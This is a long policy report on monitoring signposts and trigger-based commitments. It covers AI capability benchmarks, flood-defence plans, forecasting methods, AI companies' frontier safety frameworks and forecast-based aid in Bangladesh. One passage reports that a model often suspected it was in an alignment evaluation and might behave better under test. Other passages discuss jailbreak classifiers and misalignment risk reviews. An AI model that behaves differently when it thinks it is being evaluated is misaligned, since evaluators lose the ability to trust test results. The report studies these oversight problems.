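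Equal multiples are not equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The Government Office for Science's trend starts at 4 minutes, so almost three of its seven and a half doublings came from this easy stretch. That is a reason to prefer 3.6 months to 3 when planning, but not to expect progress to slow, since the latest figures show the exponential trend continuing.

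Even a perfectly accurate measure might track the wrong thing. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas most jobs involve context, other people and unclear goals. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time with AI companies' internal data. The benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so a trigger based on "tasks that take a week" could be met at least 15 months earlier by the benchmarks than by the internal data.

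Naam's benchmark figures are partly extrapolated from another index, and people inside companies may give AI the messiest work because it has already dealt with the rest. Still, the comparison shows that officials must decide which measure fits their plan. The benchmark may be the better guide for a policy on cyberattacks, because an attacker can try many times and easily check whether an attack worked, while internal use is probably the better guide for a policy on unemployment.

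METR has started to address this gap by adding tasks that require judgement. In one, models design AI evaluations and METR's staff mark the designs. Faisal reports that no design was good enough for METR to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. These tasks measure something more important, but they give a slower and rougher signal because there are few of them and people must mark the results.

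### False alarms and missed alarms

Lowering a trigger reduces the chance of missing a real danger but increases the chance of a false alarm. Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time*, define acting "on time" as acting early enough to prevent avoidable damage but not so early that it wastes money. They propose calculating the chance of each error for every possible trigger value before choosing one.

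The test case is the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometre Dutch dam that must withstand all but a 1-in-10,000-year event. Under the plan, managers would strengthen the dam if its risk of failure rose to 1 in 5,000, and thin part of it to make room for nature if the risk fell to 1 in 12,000. One candidate signpost detected a faster rise in sea level with very little uncertainty but was almost useless if storms became stronger instead. Another detected both changes, and some trigger values kept both kinds of error rare. An indicator that reliably detects the change its designers expected may therefore miss a different one.

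Next, they weigh the harm each kind of error would do. If a missed alarm would do far more harm than a false one, as in the verification example, the government should accept many false alarms to avoid one missed alarm. It could set its trigger on the upper end of METR's confidence interval instead of the central estimate. In February 2026, the central estimate was 12 hours, but the upper end was 66, far above the 20 or 28 hours at which the example safeguard should have started.

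If no trigger value keeps the expected harm from both false and missed alarms low, the government should act now or abandon the plan rather than wait for the signpost. Choosing a trigger is also partly political, because the people harmed by a false alarm are rarely the ones a missed alarm would hurt. Insurers and aid agencies that tie payouts to an indicator face the same trade-off.

### The Thames Estuary and the Dutch delta

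Flood defence has the longest public record of this kind of monitoring. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012 to protect London and its surroundings for the rest of the century. The agency tracks ten indicators, including mean sea level, peak surge tides, river flows, the condition of the defences, how often the Thames Barrier closes, how much people have built on the flood plain, and public attitudes to flood risk. It checks them about every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten.

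The first full review led to an updated plan in 2023, which moved the date for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. Higher walls upstream would let the barrier stay open on more moderately high tides, reducing wear and leaving more time for maintenance. The updated plan also calls for a decision by 2040 on what should protect London after about 2070, which leaves about three decades to build it.

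This is a clear case at the second step of the evidence scale, because a written plan changed in the direction the monitoring was designed to detect. It is harder to tell how much the monitoring contributed to the change, since the UK published new climate projections in 2018 and any competent review would have used them, with or without the plan's ten indicators. The indicators' more distinctive effect was probably to make reviews routine. Britain's pandemic strategy had no review schedule and went 15 years without being replaced.

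The review did not settle who would pay. The agency's ten-year programme to refurbish the estuary's defences, worth roughly £300 million, started in the mid-2010s and followed from the original plan. Much of the work due by 2050 will fall to riverside landowners and councils as well as the agency, and setting a new deadline doesn't fund it. With 27 years' notice, they had time to start slowly, but a later government could also postpone the work without anyone noticing for a decade.

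The Dutch Delta Programme has a dedicated Signal Group of ten experts on climate, water and the economy, who look for developments that would require the government to speed up or change its plans. In 2017 the group gave an early warning that sea level might rise faster than the programme's scenarios assumed, and that heavy rain was increasing. The warning about sea level prompted more research, but by 2018 it had not sped up or changed any of the planned works.

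Haasnoot and colleagues count this as a legitimate response to an uncertain signal, and it may well have been. The government set up a research programme on sea-level rise in 2019, so the warning affected some spending as well as documents. But the group's signposts had no numerical triggers. The programme defined a signal as an observed trend or change in frequency, without saying how large it must be or what would follow, so nobody could say that an action was overdue.

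The Dutch system's own users were also hard to convince. Some argued that the programme already had scenarios and a six-yearly review, so it didn't need another monitoring system. Many were not interested in its details. Few other programmes have a fund like the Dutch one, which is set up by law and worth more than €1 billion a year. The programme can therefore start works in response to a warning without first securing a new budget, but the main result was still research.

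Neither case shows that monitoring led to funding for construction. Hermans and colleagues note that governments often carry out only the small measures in their adaptation plans, or none at all. They also distinguish technical signposts, which specialists can interpret, from political ones, such as a change in how much risk the public accepts, which need other people to be involved. Experts can report that the sea is rising faster, but they can't decide for a city how much risk it will accept.

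### Working out which questions are worth asking

Flood planners know roughly which evidence matters, but people who disagree about AI often disagree about which evidence would change their minds, and a standard list of indicators won't settle that. The OECD, for example, published AI capability indicators in 2025 that rate AI on five levels for each of nine human abilities, including language, problem solving and manipulating objects. The indicators are broad and easy to read, but a ministry couldn't decide what to do just from seeing AI move from level 3 to level 4.

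The Forecasting Research Institute developed a more targeted method in *Conditional Trees* (2024). Researchers start with a question that nobody can answer soon, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and ask experts which nearer events would most change their view. Each event becomes a branch, and forecasters estimate the chance of the final outcome if the event happens and if it doesn't.

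The institute then compares questions by their value of information, which measures how much a forecaster should expect the answer to change the estimate. A simple version is the average squared change in the estimate, weighted by the probability of each answer. If the starting estimate is *p*, a question that would settle the matter completely scores *p*(1 − *p*), so any other question's score can be given as a share of that maximum.

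In this invented example, the final question is whether AI progress takes off by 2030. The starting estimate is 20%, so the maximum score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

| Question resolving in 2027 | Chance of yes | Estimate after yes | Estimate after no | Score | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event the experts disagree about | 25% | 50% | 10% | 0.030 | 19% |
| A popular benchmark record | 50% | 24% | 16% | 0.0016 | 1% |
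| A dramatic but unlikely disaster | 2% | 90% | 18.6% | 0.010 | 6% |

A good signpost has to be uncertain, and its outcome has to change the forecast. The disaster would change minds the most, but it is so unlikely that forecasters learn almost nothing when it doesn't happen. The benchmark record is uncertain, but it hardly changes the estimate either way.

The institute interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters, who produced 75 questions, then asked 8 superforecasters for the conditional estimates. The average question resolving by 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. But eight people is a small group. The scores also measure how much the forecasters expected to change their minds, and nobody can yet check whether they were right to do so.

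A question can also score highly without mattering to a decision. In the verification example, building the technology now became better than buying a prototype once the chance of take-off exceeded about 15%. The questions about the benchmark record and the disaster leave the estimate above 15% whatever the answer. Only the first question could change the choice, because a "no" would bring the estimate down to 10%. A policy team can drop a question if neither answer would change what the minister does.

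### Remote work as a signpost

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures something closer to what a finance ministry cares about than most benchmarks do. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often evaluators find the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting.

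Suppose a labour ministry needed a year to set up support for people who lose their work to AI, and wanted it ready when the index reached 40%. It would have had to start around October 2025, when AI was failing 97.5% of the projects and the result looked like good news for freelancers. Waiting for a score of even 20% or 30% would have left it a few months at most.

The score also moves in jumps. Anthropic's own comparison gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the best score roughly doubled with one company's release. A trigger at 30% would have gone off on the same day as one at 40%. A slow trend can be measured several times before it reaches a tipping point, but AI companies release only a few models a year and can keep stronger ones in-house. Officials can partly make up for this by asking companies for scores on unreleased models, if they have the power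 to.

Because the index is a percentage, it can double only once more, to about 83%. As scores approach 100%, they will distinguish less clearly between models, and the remaining failures may come from badly specified projects. METR's tests have already gone through this. A monitoring plan should therefore set a date for replacing each test, well before its expected saturation, and the old and new tests should run side by side for a while so that the series doesn't break.

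The index is also limited as a sign of unemployment, because it measures whether AI can do a project, not whether clients use AI to do it, and clients may take years to change their habits. A ministry would want a second signpost, such as the number of new freelance contracts in the same trades, which would change later but be more convincing to a finance minister.

### When the signpost reacts to being watched

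Organisations, unlike rivers, change their behaviour when they are measured. Hermans and colleagues describe a water company that required central approval for replacing equipment above a certain cost. Its engineers ordered the parts separately to stay below the threshold, which kept the system reliable but cost more. An AI company required to test each "new model" could similarly release a series of updates, each too small to count as one. Basing the requirement on the total change since the last full test would make this harder.

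AI models can also react to being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suspicion alone doesn't prove that it does, but evaluators then can't tell from a good result whether the model is safe or behaved well because it suspected a test.

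In the 30-day testing policy, this figure is the signpost for the fourth assumption. At 96%, it can't rise enough to give further warning, so the institute should already be planning for tests it can't fully trust. It could compare behaviour in tests with anonymised records of real use, or build tests from real tasks so that a model has fewer clues that it's being tested. Both methods take time to develop.

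Test results can be ambiguous even when a model doesn't suspect it is being tested, as some of Anthropic's biology results have been. An organisation should decide in advance how to treat an unclear result. If it does nothing by default until the evidence is clear, saturated tests and models that suspect they are being tested will both delay action. Both problems get worse as models become more capable.

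Governments can reverse that default for safeguards with long lead times by setting a date for work to start and using the signposts only to decide whether to postpone it. Work would then start on schedule even if a reading were missing or unreliable. Governments would sometimes fund safeguards that turn out to be early, but by the arithmetic above, a safeguard started on time will nearly always look early.

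## Trigger-based commitments at AI companies

The Dutch experts who warned about faster sea-level rise had no rule for what should follow. Since 2023, several AI companies have written rules into their frontier safety frameworks for what to do when a model reaches certain thresholds. Their models have now reached some of these thresholds, and the companies' responses are the best evidence so far of whether trigger-based commitments work for AI.

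### How a frontier safety framework works

A company starts with a threat scenario, usually much shorter than those governments write. In the most important one so far, someone with ordinary scientific training uses an AI model to make a biological weapon. The company then defines a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it to catastrophic effect.

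The company tests its models against the threshold. In biology, the tests range from written questions about laboratory methods to trials in which novices attempt the work with and without a model's help. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place. Anthropic's include classifiers, which are AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous ones, and rewards for people who find "jailbreaks", or ways around a model's defences. Anthropic must also make the model's weights harder to steal. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could use them to run the model without the safeguards.

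The framework also has to cover what happens if the safeguards aren't ready. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of larger models, or delaying their release, until its safeguards were ready. By May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* also allowed a temporary fix, as long as the company promptly reduced the risk to acceptable levels.

Companies need warning from their tests before a model reaches the threshold, so that they have time to act. Anthropic's first policy therefore included a buffer. A model that passed as safe was supposed to be far enough below the threshold that a model trained with six times as much effective computing power would be safe too. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. In its log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer,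 and that its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence. It used rough predictions instead.

### From a proposal to a dozen policies

The idea took shape in 2023, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, worked with METR on a proposal for what they called responsible scaling policies. Karnofsky hoped that a company with a public list of required safeguards would work hard to have them ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. He also hoped that governments would find it easier to require practices companies had already adopted, and that people would find it easier to agree on how dangerous AI had become when models crossed the policies' thresholds.

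Karnofsky says that getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a core goal. In its first article on the subject, METR suggested that a company with reckless competitors could keep scaling up its models instead of pausing, as long as it told its staff, its board and the authorities that further scaling was no longer safe.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-2 covered the models of the time and ASL-3 more dangerous ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about what such models could do.

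OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies, including Anthropic and these two, promised to publish such policies and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. By March 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. California, New York and the EU have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish a framework.

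Anthropic's first year under its policy went fairly well, by its own account. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Its conclusion that these lapses posed minimal risk is plausible. But it responded to the late round by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six.

### What companies did when models reached thresholds

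In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It didn't know whether the model had crossed the biological weapons threshold, but it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, and it decided that this was enough reason to add the safeguards. More than nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. In its announcement of the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that these studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

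Acting without proof was a sensible default for such a slow and ambiguous signpost. The decision also puts Anthropic's policy on the fourth step of the evidence scale, because the company acted on its commitment once it could no longer rule out that the condition had been met. No AI scenario exercise has reached that step.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, believes the company would not have built such strong defences against jailbreaks without it. Researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because the policy demanded them. Much of the remaining work was coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into products without making them slow or expensive, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Anthropic's partners, who offer its models on their own platforms, had to run the same checks. Karnofsky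 thinks the defences would have been weak if only some of these teams had treated the work as important. He is unsure whether they were worth the effort.

He calls the security results mixed. The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold its models, which makes stealing the weights much slower. But he worries that this took attention away from dull, general improvements that would protect against many kinds of attack. Employees also disagreed about whether the standard covered theft by sophisticated insiders with authorised access. On 14 May 2025, days before the release, Anthropic settled the question by amending a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, which made the standard easier to meet.

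The safeguards also had a large gap. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the biological weapons classifiers were off for 11 months in exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026 and revised its February assessment of the risk. The added danger was probably small, because contractors are easier to identify than anonymous users. But the company had judged the classifiers necessary, and for months it didn't notice that a very large number of conversations lacked them. A company that turns on a safeguard on time still has to check every month that it is working.

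OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, a system that can carry out tasks on the web. It treated the system as having reached its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A trigger can therefore fail because the promised action is unclear, even if everyone agrees the condition has arisen.

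Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level so that it has time to prepare. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in the spring of 2025, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. That August, it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra precautions because the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Google did not declare that either model had reached a critical level.

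Three companies acted on biological risk within about three months of one another, all before they had proof. This is encouraging, but the safeguards were affordable (Anthropic calls the cost of ASL-3 reasonable) and customers still got the product. None of these cases tested whether a company would hold back a model for long.

### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy before any threshold had forced a long delay. Karnofsky led the work.

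| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards too weak for a model's risk | Anthropic implied that it would pause training or release | Anthropic decides what to do and explains why in a Risk Report |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Required |
| Security against theft by governments | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
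| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must argue that it has made the risks acceptable | Threshold removed |
| AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Stricter safeguards, mostly undefined | Anthropic pursues goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap |

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment (making AI act as intended), misuse safeguards and policy. The company grades its own progress on these goals and does not treat them as hard commitments. One goal is to keep central records of all important AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff can use. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's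 safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

The new policy still contains stricter safeguards, but it lists them in a separate column of recommendations for all developers, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. Google DeepMind took a similar position in February 2025, when it described some of its safeguards as recommendations to the industry and said its own adoption might depend on what others did. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has also let it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic took this position later than the other two companies, and it had more to withdraw because its original promise was the strongest.

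Successive versions of Anthropic's policy have given it more freedom to lower its standards. According to Williams and Freund, the first policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed it if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 no longer requires a competitor to act first.

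### The case for dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's first reason was that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high. It had hoped that a crossed threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but being unable to rule out a risk is a weak argument for action.

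The second was politics. Anthropic wrote that government action had been slow and that safety had made little headway in Washington. It had expected some safeguards for the later levels to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and had hoped to coordinate with governments by the time those safeguards were needed. RAND, in its study of how to protect model weights, judged that its highest level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Without that help, Anthropic could face a long pause while its competitors carried on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

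Karnofsky gives another reason for changing the old policy. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models had not reached them. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

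People demand more evidence before they admit that a threshold has been crossed when the promised action is more drastic. Suppose evaluators think there is a 40% chance that a model has crossed one. They will probably declare it crossed, to be safe, if that means switching on classifiers that annoy a few customers, but with the same evidence they will want to be much surer if it means stopping all training for a year.

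This may have begun to happen. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, so Opus 4.6 can't have been the original cause. Anthropic had also done much of what crossing the threshold would have required by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

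Karnofsky concludes that ambitious but achievable targets work best. The company had such a target for its jailbreak defences and met it. Preparing for ASL-4 did not give staff a target of this kind. The goals were abstract and daunting, the urgency of the earlier work disappeared, and staff could either gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope for more time. Karnofsky compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he tries to beat his own record than when he tries for the world record.

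The argument is plausible, but it rests on a few goals at one company, and the person making it designed the replacement. Missing the successful target could also have delayed a launch. The Roadmap has no such threat, so the best evidence for achievable goals comes from the system that Anthropic abandoned. Karnofsky replies that staff never really sacrificed everything else to the old goals. He thinks they were motivated by knowing that the company had publicly declared a goal and that its leaders cared about it. He says it is an open question whether the Roadmap will motivate them as much.

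### The critics and the replies

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and keeping it would have been a convincing signal of danger. They doubt that a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk but justifies release would have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports. If the problem is that no company can act alone, they argue, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

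A more serious charge is that people had relied on the promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the evidence. When an outsider complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the commitment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Ruben Bloom recalls hearing from employees in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. The scaling policy replaced that assurance after it lapsed, but the policy did not hold either.

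On this view, the promise was valuable to Anthropic because it seemed binding. It reassured critics, helped recruit people who worried about AI, and made it easier to defend working at a company in the race. Anthropic got those benefits years before the promise became a burden. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change openly rather than quietly break the policy later, but that people should still trust the company less as a result. Habryka also believes the old policy was unworkable, and he blames the company for publishing it.

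Karnofsky says that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that the policy was binding, and he takes significant responsibility for the decision to change it. He points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy and that early versions had exit clauses. He also thinks that no leading company would have slowed down much because of such a policy, so the promise did little good. A lone pause, he argues, would mostly help less careful competitors. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that the company had misjudged how promising the environment for policy and coordination would be by 2026.

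Williams and Freund ended up more positive than they began. They saw three choices for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exit clause while playing down the added risk, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third option. They also noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place.

The replies deal well with whether pausing alone would have been wise, but less well with whether the old policy was a commitment at all. A trigger-based commitment is useful because it makes changing course harder when the condition arises. Anthropic wrote the rule, judged whether the condition had arisen, and could change the rule or the judgment at any time. It changed them when its leaders could see the condition coming. The Seoul promise is also still on record, and it is hard to reconcile with a policy that lets the company continue when its safeguards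 fall short.

### Who checks the company's work

Anthropic sets its Roadmap goals, decides whether it has met them, and chooses what to remove from its public reports. By April 2026 it had reported meeting two goals, both fairly easy: launching its "moonshot" projects on information security, and finishing an internal report on whether changing how it keeps user data would improve its safeguards.

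A harder target was for Anthropic to be better at finding jailbreaks than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them through its bug bounty. Anthropic announced in October that it had met this target almost three months early with an automated system. It compared the system's results with those of bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. This is a real result and harder to fake than a launch, but Anthropic ran both sides of the comparison and judged the outcome. Finishing early could mean that the team did well or that the target was too easy, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

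The Risk Reports have had more outside scrutiny. In May 2026 METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the first report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. This did not show that the risk was high. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic had given the reviewers confidential material, which suggests that it wanted more than praise.

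The second report came out in August and covered February to July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and still rated the risk from automated research as low, though with less conviction. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections without changing the report's conclusions. He also finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the main threats. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have cyber thresholds.

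Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. That review may catch mistakes, but it makes little sense as a check on whether Claude can be trusted.

METR reviewed two sections of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR examined the section on automated research much more closely, with access to extensive private data. METR helped invent scaling policies, so it has some stake in the idea, but it has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in its reviews.

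Two changes have made outside checks somewhat more independent. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to demand an external review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic says it also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with Accenture. But these reviewers mostly assess how dangerous the models are. Checking that every safeguard is switched on, in every product and for every contractor, is more like a financial audit. A third party reviews once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but a lapse like the one with the contractors could last most of a year before the next review.

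### The threshold Anthropic declared in November 2026

Anthropic soon had to apply the new policy to its hardest case, the threshold for automated AI research. It had changed or clarified the threshold's definition three times between March 2025 and April 2026. The threshold is now met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due to AI.

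Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective computing power grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling the rate is a much higher bar than doubling each researcher's output, because twice as much research does not necessarily produce results twice as fast.

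In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the danger from the mid-July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

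A factor of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold of 2.0, and the uncertainty in such estimates is far larger than that. METR spent 11 weeks on a separate assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate was roughly two, but ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Better testing is unlikely to make a threshold of exactly 2.0 easy to apply soon, so the rule for doubtful cases matters more than the number.

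On 10 November Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market listing that the threshold had been met. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, because current models had not clearly met the definition. The day before the filing, it had published a document on Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with uncertainty, that this model had not reached the threshold. Both judgements can be true because the document concerned only that model, while the filing covered the company's whole research effort.

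This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that companies will be more honest about thresholds if crossing one has milder consequences. He expected the equivalent finding under the old policy to require a pause or slowdown. Under the new one, Anthropic acted on a forecast without waiting for proof, which is how a signpost with a long lead time should be used. But the filing itself may also explain the candour. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to insist on accuracy. An earlier version of the filing had already admitted that the company failed to notice a past acceleration until after it happened.

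Declaring the threshold met created few new obligations. The policy calls for the security projects, the central records, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, better jailbreak-finding, and reports on all of these with at least one outside reviewer. Much of this was already on the Roadmap, and Anthropic had reported finishing the jailbreak goal a month earlier. For the same threshold, the policy recommends that the industry have security strong enough to resist even well-resourced attackers, but it does not commit Anthropic to it. In its filing, Anthropic says it is still "evaluating the implications".

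According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. Amodei announced this on 30 November, in the same essay in which he rejected a pause in AI development. Anthropic's policy did not require this, but the company had said explicitly in April that it remained free to take such steps anyway. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July, was still the newest when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. The pause is therefore a decision by the company's current leaders, who can end it whenever they choose.

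Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This is a bigger promise than the one the company withdrew in February, but it has no threshold, no test and no outside judge of whether the condition has been met.

In April, Mowshowitz wrote that he placed more hope in a company taking a stand now than in its promise to take one later. He also promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. The release pause is only five days old, so it is too early to say whether it will meet those conditions.

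## Triggers set by governments and public funders

Anthropic could rewrite its trigger-based commitments because it had made them to itself. Governments and public funders can make such commitments harder to take back by passing a law, signing a contract or setting money aside. Aid agencies, fisheries managers and bank regulators have used triggers of this kind for years, and researchers have measured some of the results.

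### A flood forecast in Bangladesh

Flood aid usually arrives late because agencies start asking for money only after the damage is done. Poole, of the Centre for Disaster Protection, adds that politics can influence the response. When Bangladesh flooded severely in 2019, cash from the UN's emergency fund reached households 100 days after the water peaked.

In 2020 the UN agreed in advance which forecast would release the money, who would receive it, and that it would come from the same fund. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN agency that made the payments, had been developing forecast-based aid in Bangladesh since 2015, according to the Anticipation Hub.

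The plan had two triggers, both tied to a gauge on the Jamuna River. The first was a ten-day forecast giving a more than 50% chance that the river would exceed a flow expected once in five years and stay above it for three days. That trigger was met on 4 July. It released no money, but WFP staff started phoning households on existing lists of vulnerable people to check their details. The second trigger was a five-day forecast of a water level 0.85 metres above the government's danger mark. It was met on 11 July, which committed WFP to paying. More than half of the households got their money on 14 July, three days before the river was due to peak at the gauge.

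WFP sent 4,500 taka, about two weeks' spending on food, to 23,434 households. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, surveyed recipients by phone 10 to 12 weeks later. They could not assign cash at random in an emergency, so they compared 6,803 households that WFP had picked to receive the money with 2,235 on the same lists, often in the same village, that got nothing. Those 2,235 households had no working account with bKash, the only mobile-money company WFP had time to contract.

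| Outcome | Households not sent cash | Households sent cash |
|---|---|---|
| Children ate three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Did anything to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 62% less likely |

Households that got the cash payment, worth about $53, also lost slightly fewer animals and crops, but adults' diets and the amounts people borrowed barely differed.

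The comparison is good but imperfect. The two groups had similar homes, families and phones, though the recipients were slightly better educated, and the researchers had no data on income before the flood. The figure for whole days without food comes from a smaller survey five months later and depends on people's memories. The main comparison is between early cash and no cash, so it can't show how much more the same money helps before a flood than after one. It also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the warning its arrival gave, since only 60% of the comparison group had heard that a flood was coming.

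Even so, the pilot is on the fourth step of the evidence scale, because WFP paid when the forecast reached the agreed level, and there is a good case for placing it on the fifth. Its biggest failure was that WFP paid fewer than 60% of the 40,000 households it had aimed to reach, largely because it relied on one payment company. WFP would probably have reached many more if it had signed a contract with a second company before the flood season.

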